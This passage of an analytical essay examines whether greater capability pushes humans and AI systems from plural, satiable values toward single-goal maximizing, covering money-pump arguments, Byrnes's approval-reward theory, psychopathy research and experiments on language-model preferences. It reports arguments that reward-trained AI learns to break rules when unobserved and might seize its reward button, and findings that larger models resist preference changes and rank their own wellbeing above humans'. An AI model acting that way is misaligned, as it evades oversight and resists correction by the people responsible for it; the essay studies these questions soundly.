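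Ngo's account is awkward for shard theory. In his example, a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is only a tool, and starts lying whenever it helps. The old value was part of the negotiation but had almost no influence afterward. He adds that new situations may trigger this process. A politician who promises to govern well may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election, in which case voters can learn little from the politician's modest aims beforehand.

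Ngo accepts that this is very speculative. He also describes an opposite process, in which someone who starts out caring about friendship in general may come to care mostly about a few particular friends. People who have been through both processes may hold a grand theory and also have attachments that it can't easily explain.

### Bliss or nothingness

Two people who simplify their values in slightly different ways can end up wanting opposite things. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering. The two groups are very similar as people, even in how they think and the blogs they write, but with enough power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would empty it.

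Let h be the happiness in the world and s the suffering. A simple version of each view is

classical: h − s

negative: −s

Classical and negative utilitarians both assign a value of 100 to a vaccine that prevents 100 units of suffering, so they can run a clinic together for years without disagreeing. But if they could settle a distant galaxy, adding a million units of happiness and a thousand of suffering, classical utilitarians would value this at 999,000 and negative utilitarians at −1,000.

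Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander. Several lines of the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network share track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so on that stretch it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes. Further on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, which are far apart. Everyday moral choices are like the shared stretch, in that different moral principles lead to the same actions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* makes the same point with a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient pleasure-producing systems, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. AI Impacts also notes that people might agree much more after long reflection.

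These examples support the pessimists, because nothing has to change except what people are able to do. But they concern people who have already reduced their values to one. A negative utilitarian who also loved her sister would have a strong reason not to empty the universe, however much suffering that would prevent. Carlsmith himself expects that many humans would create a fairly good future even with enormous power. He thinks people live together peacefully partly because they share some norms, and partly because no one has enough power to impose their preferred future on everyone else. Karnofsky notes that effective altruists who disagree about whether more people would be good or bad currently try hard to cooperate.

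### Money pumps

Some arguments for unity apply to any sensible agent, whatever it values. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic with three job offers who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A corrupt dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. She ends up with A again, $60 poorer. An agent with circular preferences can lose money this way indefinitely, so one that learned from its losses would presumably drop those preferences.

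A different problem for people with many values is that they often can't compare two options. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. If they valued the two equally, the dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap, and preferences with such gaps are incomplete. No utility function can describe them, because it would give each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

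A dishonest trader might exploit the gap in the person's preferences. Suppose the person owns the egg, swaps it for the album, and then pays a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. Their preferences allow both trades, but they end up where they started with one dollar less. If gaps like this cause losses, a capable agent would close them by putting all its values on one scale, and pessimists would have a reason to expect its values to merge.

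### A contract about pizza

Gaps can also make people miss improvements. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, illustrate this with themselves choosing a pizza together. They give the toppings these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David start with one pizza and receive random offers to exchange it, which either of them can veto. John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni. So they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would like the result.

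Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. Suppose they would receive 20 offers of the first kind and 40 of the second. John agrees to accept all 20, and David agrees to let a coin toss decide each of the 40. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The net effect is to replace 20 mushroom pizzas with 20 pepperoni, and each man gains 20 units of utility.

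The same could happen within one person who loves both family and work and rejects any change that is worse for either. Wentworth once argued that such a person could manage well with incomplete preferences, but Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences of this kind has an incentive to change itself until it has a single utility function.

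### Keeping the gaps

Thornley's answer to the dishonest trader is that an agent should never settle for something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Someone who has given up the egg can keep the album or take the egg back for free, but won't pay a dollar to get it back. This policy never makes them act against a preference, and it protects them from every trick of this sort, as long as they know which trades are coming.

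In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general version for agents that are uncertain about the future. The agent compares whole plans and avoids any plan that is worse than another available one by all its standards. If David and John could see that mushroom might lead to anchovy and then to pepperoni, they would accept both exchanges without a contract. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their example is odd because the two men think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that the example fits cases where evolution, a training process or something else shapes a short-sighted agent in advance.

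Petersen also considers whether an agent that follows such a rule would gradually fill the gaps in its preferences by making choices. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. Petersen proves that this process has a limit when agents meet options they had never thought of, and that some sets of options always remain incomparable for them.

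*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes from these replies that a rational agent need not maximize expected utility. It also cites research on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences break the usual rules. The philosopher Adam Bales likewise rejects the argument that advanced AI must maximize utility to avoid exploitation. He suggests that working out what goals a system is likely to have can matter more than finding the right formal model of how it decides.

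*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a fully rational person can appear to have limited rationality when researchers force them to choose between options they can't compare. A woman who picks the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday may have two values that she can't weigh against each other, even though she may seem confused or careless.

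So money pumps are a much weaker argument against plural values than they first seem. Even if they forced an agent to adopt a single ranking, that ranking could be a compromise. David and John's contract favours pepperoni over anchovy and mushroom, though pepperoni is neither man's favourite. Their merged preferences are still moderate because they reflect both men's tastes.

### Difficulty or veto

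Believing in one principle isn't especially hard. A philosophy student can become a utilitarian in an afternoon. But few people then let the principle decide how they treat their friends. If Karnofsky is right, few do so even among people who have thought about it for years and work with others who agree with them. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this well, because these people have already done the intellectual work.

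Karnofsky wrote that he would have trouble feeling comfortable with any conclusion against honesty, even if the reasoning for it seemed good. He has enough self-control to lie, but he values honesty for its own sake as well as for its usefulness, and he gives it some power to overrule arguments. He approves of it having that power, which is what Turner's defender would have predicted.

A pessimist can answer that an observer can't tell a veto from a failure of will. A utilitarian who spends Saturday with a sick friend, instead of working to pay for hundreds of vaccines, may be glad or ashamed to be that sort of person. Someone who was ashamed would weaken their attachment to the friend if they could. The surveys on enhancement drugs suggest that most people would rather keep their kindness as it is, though probably few respondents were committed utilitarians.

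Difficulty seems to matter more in the next step, working out what the principle requires. Even a strict utilitarian can't forecast most of the consequences of a lie, and so has good reason to follow the ordinary rule against lying. This restraint would weaken as a person became better at forecasting, or merely more confident. Bankman-Fried had made a fortune by putting numbers on messy situations, so he had more reason than most people to trust his own estimates.

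On balance, the conflict with their other values explains better than weak optimization why so few people live by one principle, at least among those who profess one. But Cowen's game suggests another reason such people are hard to find. If a thousand people each staked everything they owned on ten rounds of double or nothing, with a 51% chance of winning each round, about 999 would be ruined and the remaining one would have 1,024 times their original wealth. People who bet this way could therefore be fairly common among the very rich even if they are very rare in the population.

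## Earning to give, saving for a car and the wish for approval

Karnofsky would feel uncomfortable concluding that he ought to lie, even if the argument seemed good. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks feelings like this come mostly from wanting to be someone other people would admire. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he argues that this wish is a large part of why people don't lie, manipulate or grab power whenever it would get them what they want.

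Byrnes is a pessimist about AI and expects powerful future systems to be ruthless. But he thinks pessimists need to explain why humans usually aren't, and he finds the existing explanations wrong or too vague. He rejects both shard theory's account and the claim that people aren't smart and reflective enough to be ruthless.

Some of his other remarks suggest why he doubts that people lack the ability. After one good meal at a restaurant, someone can plan to return a month later, allow for the holiday bus timetable and find a way around construction work. People also use their understanding of others against their enemies. For example, they put locks on prisons because they know that prisoners want to leave. Most people could therefore exploit their friends much more than they do. A pessimist can still say that taking over a country is much harder than exploiting a friend, and that few people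 would know how to do it.

### How approval becomes pride

Byrnes thinks evolution gave the brain dozens of innate rewards and punishments, such as pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry. He calls one of them Approval Reward. Suppose a man and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. He feels good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems annoyed. The effect is strongest when she is a friend or someone he looks up to.

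The brain also learns to produce the feeling when Zoe isn't there. Someone afraid of spiders tenses when told there is one behind them. Similarly, the man can get a faint version of Zoe's approval by imagining that she has heard what he did. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day, or about once every six waking seconds, mostly without noticing. He thinks this is what people call pride. When someone important to him praises one of his blog posts, he wants to reread it at once, and he suspects he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

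Approval also affects which desires people regard as their own. Imagine a woman who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, she will probably say she wants to walk and is addicted to her book. Among studious friends, she would say she wants to read but is too restless. People use willpower, therapy and drugs to support the desires they endorse, so her friends' tastes could determine which desire she tries to weaken. The same may be true of many people who take appetite drugs.

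### A robot with a secret reward button

Most AI training rewards a system for what it visibly does or achieves. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist", and in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* he argues that they eventually produce AI that only pretends to cooperate.

Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want her to notice it following the rules, and would break them when she couldn't see. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he says this kind of training turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He thinks that if she let the robot see the button, it would want her to press it, and might eventually seize the button.

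The robot is like Turner's evaluation-child, who cares whether his mother judges that he is working hard. A human boy who thinks of copying his homework may imagine a teacher he admires finding out. He feels bad while the plan is still an idea, so the punishment doesn't depend on anyone catching him. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing the spider can't escape doesn't immediately calm a person. He admits that the effect may be weak when someone is sure of getting away with it. Still, it suggests how a mother's praise could produce a boy who cares about working hard, which Turner had left unexplained.

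Byrnes also disagrees with shard theory here. Pope and Turner's baby came to want juice because reward strengthened her thoughts about juice, so rewarding a robot for obedience might similarly make it like obeying. Byrnes thinks the robot would soon lose any such liking, because it would get just as much reward by disobeying unseen. He relies mostly on argument, along with the experience of people who built reward-trained agents before language models became dominant and found that the agents exploited whatever loopholes their objectives contained.

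### Saving money and studying chemistry

Byrnes thinks people who save for three months to buy a car usually start getting their reward straight away, although they seem to be accepting something unpleasant now for a reward later. They feel proud of saving, and they tell their friends how it is going or imagine telling them.

He makes the same argument about an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she wants to be a doctor in fifteen years. In reinforcement learning, the standard method of training an AI by reward, an agent multiplies a future reward by a discount factor for each step it has to wait. If the factor is 0.99 per day, a reward fifteen years away keeps only this fraction of its value:

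0.99⁵⁴⁷⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁴

The discount factor would have to be about 0.99987 for the reward to keep half its value. But Byrnes thinks the factor is irrelevant. The student has never become a doctor, so the rewards of being one can't have taught her to study chemistry. Something has to make the class attractive to her now, and he thinks it is almost always approval.

If Byrnes is right, people will rarely start a plan that everyone they admire would find strange or shameful, however well it might work. That would rule out many extreme plans before anyone compared their results.

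Some readers thought Byrnes was using approval to explain too much. One suggested that making progress towards a goal feels good in itself, and mentioned ageing parents who had started exercising only partly for their child's approval. Another said a concept that covers saving for a car could cover almost anything, and couldn't see what it predicted that other theories didn't. Byrnes agreed that people have many other drives. For example, a hungry person may plan a trip to buy food while feeling embarrassed about it.

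One could test the theory on people who save in secret and whose friends all think cars are a waste of money. If the theory is right, they should find saving harder than people with encouraging friends do. But Byrnes also says rebels usually get their norms from somewhere else, such as film characters or historical figures. If the secret savers found saving just as easy, he could say they had imagined a different audience, so the theory would be hard to refute with this test.

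### When a community admires the plan

Earning to give means taking a better-paid job to donate more to charity. Byrnes says ordinary people who hear about it tend to assume that the donor really wants the money and status. They are used to people getting approval for the first step of a long plan, so a plan whose first step gets none looks like a lie. Earning to give has become more common over the past decade, probably, he thinks, because effective altruists now admire it.

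The timing fits, but effective altruists also publicised the idea, recommended charities and attracted people who already wanted to give. It would be more informative to compare people who found the argument equally convincing but differed in whether their friends admired earning to give.

The example also shows that approval doesn't always make people moderate. Someone who chooses a career so they can give away much of the salary pursues charity further than most people do, and on Byrnes's account approval keeps them going. He notes that people can come to admire honesty or ruthlessness, depending on their friends and idols. One of Karnofsky's readers listed the wish to seem hardcore among the pressures towards extremes, and a group that admired maximizers, like Bankman-Fried, could make that pressure stronger. *Social Reward Questionnaire (SRQ)* found that people who enjoyed admiration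 more also tended to be more narcissistic, so a strong wish for approval doesn't guarantee restraint.

### Psychopathy as a test

If the wish for approval restrains people, those who care little about approval should be less restrained than others of equal intelligence. Byrnes thinks sociopaths, who he estimates are about 1% of people, care little about it. He suspects that their low physiological arousal weakens both Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward, his term in *Social drives 1* (2025) for what makes other people's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant.

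Psychologists usually speak of psychopathy, a mixture of traits, including lack of empathy, manipulativeness and impulsiveness, that everyone has to some degree. Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, gave 505 people online questionnaires about these traits and about which social experiences they enjoyed. Aldridge-Waddon, Vanova and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-specific aberrations of social reward processing in dimensional schizotypy and psychopathy*, used similar questionnaires with 154 people. The table shows how closely the total psychopathy score was related to each kind of enjoyment, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 no relationship and −1 a perfect opposite.

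| Enjoyment of | Foulkes and colleagues | Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Being admired | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| Being kind and fair | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Being cruel | 0.70 | 0.63 |

In the larger study, psychopathic traits account for about half of the variation in how much people said they enjoyed cruelty, though some of this overlap arises because both questionnaires ask about callousness. The same traits account for less than 1% of the variation in enjoying admiration, and neither figure for admiration differs reliably from zero. Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues did find that people who scored high on the emotional side of psychopathy, such as lack of empathy, enjoyed admiration slightly less (−0.18).

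Foulkes and colleagues also timed the reactions of 110 people in tasks that offered money, shown as a pound sign, or approval, shown as Facebook's thumbs-up. The more manipulative participants were comparatively faster for the thumbs-up than for the pound sign. This fits poorly with Byrnes's account, which implies that these people should have cared less about approval.

Byrnes could answer that a manipulator can enjoy admiration because it is useful, since he accepts that people sometimes seek prestige as a means to something else. His theory also depends heavily on the pride people feel when nobody is watching, which neither study measured. But if that is right, the studies don't show that psychopathic people lack Approval Reward. They fit better with a lack of sympathy, which could explain cruelty on its own.

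A reader of *Social drives 2* similarly said she felt almost no guilt or concern for others but was very sensitive to what people thought of her. Byrnes speculated that she might feel guilt without noticing it. One case can't settle the matter, but it suggests that a person can want approval without having much wish to avoid hurting people.

### Callous, impulsive and not single-minded

Greater intelligence doesn't explain the behaviour of psychopathic people. Hervey Cleckley, who wrote the first formal criteria for psychopathy, thought that psychopaths were usually cleverer than average. According to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, later research has generally found only a weak link between psychopathy and intelligence, though particular traits may differ. Testing Byrnes's prediction requires comparing the behaviour of people of equal intelligence.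 González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, note that researchers have largely neglected how intelligence affects the link between psychopathy and aggression.

The link between psychopathy and sexual aggression is well established. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* (West, Du and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 sets of results and found a moderate relationship. There is less evidence about crimes that take more planning. *Organized crime groups* pooled four studies of whether people with psychopathy or antisocial personality disorder were more likely to belong to such groups. The best estimate was that their odds were about six times as high, but the plausible range ran from a fifth as high to more than 150 times as high.

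People with strong psychopathic traits seem less restrained in how they treat others, but there is much less evidence that they devote themselves to a single goal. Many are impulsive and easily bored, which Byrnes attributes to low arousal, so they are poor examples of what a patient planner without Approval Reward would do. Better examples may exist outside prisons and psychology studies. Byrnes describes a former boss as a high-functioning sociopath who became head of research at a major American university. But this is Byrnes's own diagnosis, and a successful career doesn't show that the boss lived an extreme life.

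Byrnes's own theory doesn't predict single-mindedness either. In a footnote to *6 reasons*, he considers an AI that has no Approval Reward and wants two things. It could get more of one by no longer wanting the other, but he thinks it would more likely keep wanting both and divide its time between them. It would do so indefinitely if each additional amount of either thing were worth less to it, as with Omar's home, friends and music. Such an AI might cheat and steal for both goals.

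Approval therefore explains why people avoid ruthless methods better than it explains why they divide their lives among several goals. Byrnes still needs something like satiation to explain that division. One commenter suggested that human motives are mostly appetites whose strength depends on how recently a person satisfied them and on what is within reach. Byrnes had some quibbles but agreed that approval isn't the only reason people don't resemble maximizers.

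Another reader offered autistic people as a counterexample, saying they often care more about truth than about social approval and yet commit fewer crimes. Byrnes replied that many autistic people have unusually strong social reactions, because if they had none, looking someone in the eye would be no more unpleasant for them than looking at a plant.

### An unproven circuit

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposed that a small circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces both approval and sympathy. In this account, when a person notices someone else, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, so any feeling that arises in that moment can represent what the other person feels. Byrnes was fairly confident about some of the components, but called his explanations of particular social instincts speculative and at best oversimplified. Nobody has identified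 the neurons that would mark another person as friend or enemy. The revised version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the theory as a sketch.

The behavioural claim could be true even if the account of the circuit is wrong. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues on separate grounds that approval and disapproval have rewarded and punished behaviour since early in human history, and so helped to spread norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival view, in which people have psychological mechanisms specifically for learning norms, following them and punishing those who break them. On that view, a person could keep a promise without caring, even unconsciously, about how it would look.

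Punishment is hard for Byrnes to explain. A reader asked why anyone first punished people for breaking harmless norms, when doing so could not yet win approval. Byrnes suggested that it starts with ordinary conflict. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, so Alice gets angry because Beth's preference threatens her dinner. Onlookers learn that anger shows what a person values. Later, Carol can impress Doris, who loves honesty, by getting angry at a liar.

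An optimist could accept all this and count the wish for approval as one more value that depends on context, since it varies with who is watching and whom a person admires. Byrnes gives it a larger role because it also influences which of their other desires people endorse. But he agrees with optimists that human restraint comes from what people want, and with pessimists that greater intelligence wouldn't give that restraint to a mind that lacked it.

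### What power does to approval

One reader suggested that people don't need an innate reward for approval, because doing what their community approves of is a sensible policy in an unpredictable world. A stranger who gets a generous tip today might save the tipper's life tomorrow. Byrnes answered by comparing this policy to the rule that one should wear boots in snow. As he got older he understood the reason for the rule, and now he sometimes goes without boots. A more intelligent agent would likewise drop a rule about approval whenever breaking it was to its advantage. If the reward is innate, greater intelligence wouldn't remove it, and might even make people better at imagining how others would react.

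Power can weaken the restraint that comes from wanting approval. Byrnes thinks disapproval may have no effect on people who ignore those who disapprove, see them as enemies or as unimportant, or wrongly believe they approve. Powerful people can choose their company, and they enjoy being around people who praise them. Their subordinates also want to please them, and Byrnes says he has felt this pull himself when talking to famous people he admires. A ruler could still want approval strongly and hear only approval while doing terrible things to people far away.

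People who could edit their own minds might change whose approval they imagine. One reader of *6 reasons* claimed to have done this without any drug, by replacing the imagined judge with a fictional character they chose. The reader had been "pathologically selfless" but began to feel proud of selfish actions, and was hardly affected any more by the deaths of loved ones. The wish for approval may do little to prevent such changes. Byrnes thinks it gives people no particular reason to keep their present values, and that if their friends and idols admire people who grow and change, they will want to change too.

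Byrnes expects an AI trained mainly by reward to have no Approval Reward unless its programmers deliberately add it, which they don't yet know how to do. Language models could pick up something similar by imitating people, but he takes no position on whether it would last as the models became more powerful. He is also not confident that adding Approval Reward to a powerful AI would make it safe. One commenter pointed out that people can tell what birds like and dislike but don't care whether a bird approves of their lunch, and that a powerful AI might come to regard human approval the same way.

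## Language models as their capability grows

Language models may have picked up a desire for approval, and other human restraints, from their training text. Researchers can partly measure whether these restraints last as models become more capable. Every few months, developers do something close to multiplying a model's intelligence and watching what happens to its values, which nobody can do with a person.

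A language model is an imperfect substitute for a person. It first learns to predict vast amounts of human text, and its developers then train it with rewards, for example for answers that people like or code that passes tests. It doesn't need to eat or save for old age. It may also avoid extremes only because the people who wrote the text did, and in that case we can't learn from its moderation why those people were moderate.

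Comparisons between models are also limited because a larger model has often learned from different text and different rewards than a smaller one, so its preferences may differ for reasons unrelated to ability. The best-controlled tests keep the same model and give it more time to think, more attempts or more freedom.

### The mouse and the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Alex Turner and several colleagues reported an early search for context-dependent motives in a much simpler system, a small neural network that steered a simulated mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained it in mazes that always had cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to choose the cheese if the cheese was close to where the two routes split. Eleven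 of the network's internal channels tracked the cheese's position, and Turner's team could partly redirect the mouse by changing them.

The network had learned two aims, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued, much as shard theory would predict. But the network couldn't reflect on its aims, and pessimists expect values to merge mainly in minds that can reflect on them.

### Keeping two quantities in balance

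*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could behave as though they had satiable wants, such as hunger, over many steps. It used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did every task ten times, for 100 steps each time. At each step, the model saw the current quantities and its latest reward, and answered with whole numbers.

| Task | What the model had to do | What usually happened |
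|---|---|---|
| One set point | Eat enough to keep one bodily quantity near its target | Success |
| Two set points | Keep two independent quantities near their targets | One quantity rose far above its target |
| Two harvests | Divide ten units a step between two goods, with falling rewards for each | One good took everything |
| Growing potatoes | Harvest from a stock that regrows faster when more is left | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

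Pihlakas and Kuriakose published no overall failure rates, so we don't know how often the models began maximizing one quantity. They call the failures on the second and third tasks systematic, though some runs finished without failing. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that once a model began to fail, it usually didn't recover.

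In one especially bad run with two set points, both at 100, GPT-4o mini handled the first few steps well, then began to overfeed the second quantity. From step 31 it chose 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and it kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was eating 325 units at a time. The quantity ended about 11,000 above its target. An animal with the set points that Keramati and Gutkin describe would have found nearly all of those meals unpleasant. The model's reward fell too, because the task gave the highest reward for staying near the target.

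In another run, GPT-4o mini was told that it would do best by balancing its two harvests. It began with five units of each good, then shifted one unit per step from one to the other until it was taking none and ten. It repeated that choice for the remaining 94 steps. If the rewards had been logarithmic, one more unit of the neglected good would by then have been worth nearly nine times as much as one more of the other.

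Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may fall back on maximizing when it is uncertain, because much of AI training rewards more of something without limit. This would support the pessimists, since it implies that the model is still a maximizer beneath its moderate behavior. But they also suggest that a model may simply continue the pattern of its own recent answers. The results fit this second explanation well. The harvests count down from five to zero, and the meals grow by five units at a time. In the potato task, GPT-4o mini fell into harvesting two, three and four potatoes over and over, even when the stock had reached its limit and it could safely have taken more, as a hidden maximizer would have done.

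Copying doesn't explain why both models could keep one quantity steady but not two, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave the cause open. Whatever caused that failure, the models went to extremes because they handled the task badly. One overate by thousands of units while losing reward, whereas pessimists usually expect a weak optimizer to be moderate.

Giving models more freedom can also make them less moderate. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin, Lee and Kim, 2025), cited by Pihlakas and colleagues, reports that models playing simulated slot machines went bankrupt considerably more often when they could set their own targets and choose the size of their bets. A tight limit on bets had helped keep them solvent, as a small budget kept Nora from buying land.

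BioBlue has no results for newer models. A related test called Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time, provides some evidence. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running AI agents, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop it rarely escaped. The collapses were not clearly connected to the model's memory filling up.

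Those results are from early 2025, when models were already getting better at long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models completed half of the tasks that take skilled people about 50 minutes, and that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Models that kept drifting off as GPT-4o mini did would be unlikely to keep up with that trend. But the BioBlue tasks require a model to notice repeatedly that it has enough, whereas a programming task ends when the program works. We would have to run the BioBlue tasks on current models to find out whether they have improved at this too.

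### Five hundred outcomes

Pessimists expect a mind's values to merge into one utility function as the mind becomes more capable. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for signs of this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model many pairs of these descriptions and asked which event it would prefer.

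A model doesn't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x averages one point more than y and both have a spread of 0.7, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the others.

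The predictions were better for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences, like those that cost Gustafsson's academic $60. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle. On questions with no fixed list of answers, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time.

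This looks like the merger that pessimists predict, but a utility function needn't favour extremes. Omar has one, and he lives a balanced life at any budget. Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' preferences about quantities often followed a curve of the same kind as Omar's. For N units of some good,

U = a ln N + b

where a and b are constants for that good. An agent with these preferences would have reason to spread its resources widely. The experiment couldn't rule out a faint preference like Nora's liking for land, which would show only at quantities far beyond those in the questions. And diminishing returns aren't always welcome. If N is a number of lives, the formula values going from 1,000 to 2,000 no more than going from one to two.

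Some of the preferences were worrying in themselves. GPT-4o, for instance, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences reversed in future, as one would expect of agents that protect their goals. But they were more opposed to gaining power by force. If greater capability alone pushed models towards extremes, we would expect them to become more tolerant of coercion.

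### When the ranking doesn't reach the behaviour

All these results come from what models say they would prefer, and critics doubt that such answers reveal stable values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews experiments in which models' results on political and personality questionnaires shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the format of the answers. The rankings in *Utility Engineering* were sturdier, staying coherent when researchers translated the questions into seven languages, rephrased them or put unrelated text before them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* argues that context is the larger problem, because the same model can show different preferences when deployed for a different purpose.

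*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites one study in which a model's values looked more or less consistent depending on how the researchers asked about them. It cites another in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from the ones their choices revealed.

Newer models still rank outcomes consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, on questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the held-out choices, compared with 50% for guessing. But outcomes that a model ranked highly did not reliably work as incentives for it. This matters for the proposal to satisfy AIs' cheap wants, because offering a model what it prefers won't secure its cooperation if it doesn't act on its preferences.

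Models also have trouble applying another person's values consistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave models a written description of what a person wanted, asked for numerical judgements about a set of items, and found that no single stable utility in dollars could account for the answers. This result concerns how well models represent a person's preferences, so it doesn't contradict the finding that models rank outcomes coherently for themselves.

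Larger language models give answers that fit a single ranking better, but it isn't clear that these rankings have more control over what the models do. The models may be like a person who ranks charities carefully but never donates to any of them. This evidence only weakly supports the pessimists, whose argument requires a mind that both has a unified goal and pursues it. Optimists can point to the role of context, but they also have to explain why the fit improves as models grow.

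### Consistent and scattered mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through the mistakes models make. A powerful AI might do harm because it steadily pursues the wrong goal, or because its behaviour is a mess that serves no goal at all. To tell these apart, they gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

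error = bias² + variance

A model's error comes from bias, the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance, how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but much less consistent.

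*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that answers may vary more after long reasoning for a reason that would apply to anyone, not just models. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain could lead to any of them.

The results for size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) points out that coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments. For example, it rose on four of the five groups of questions for the Gemma 3 models.

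RobertM's main objection is that the measure is a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it rarely made errors. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Large model | 2 | 8 | 10 | 80% |
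| Large model, averaging 32 answers | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 11% |

The large model is better in every way, including that its answers vary less than the small model's, but it has four times the error-incoherence. In a reply to RobertM, a member of the research team accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the scattered errors have at least three causes, which need different remedies.

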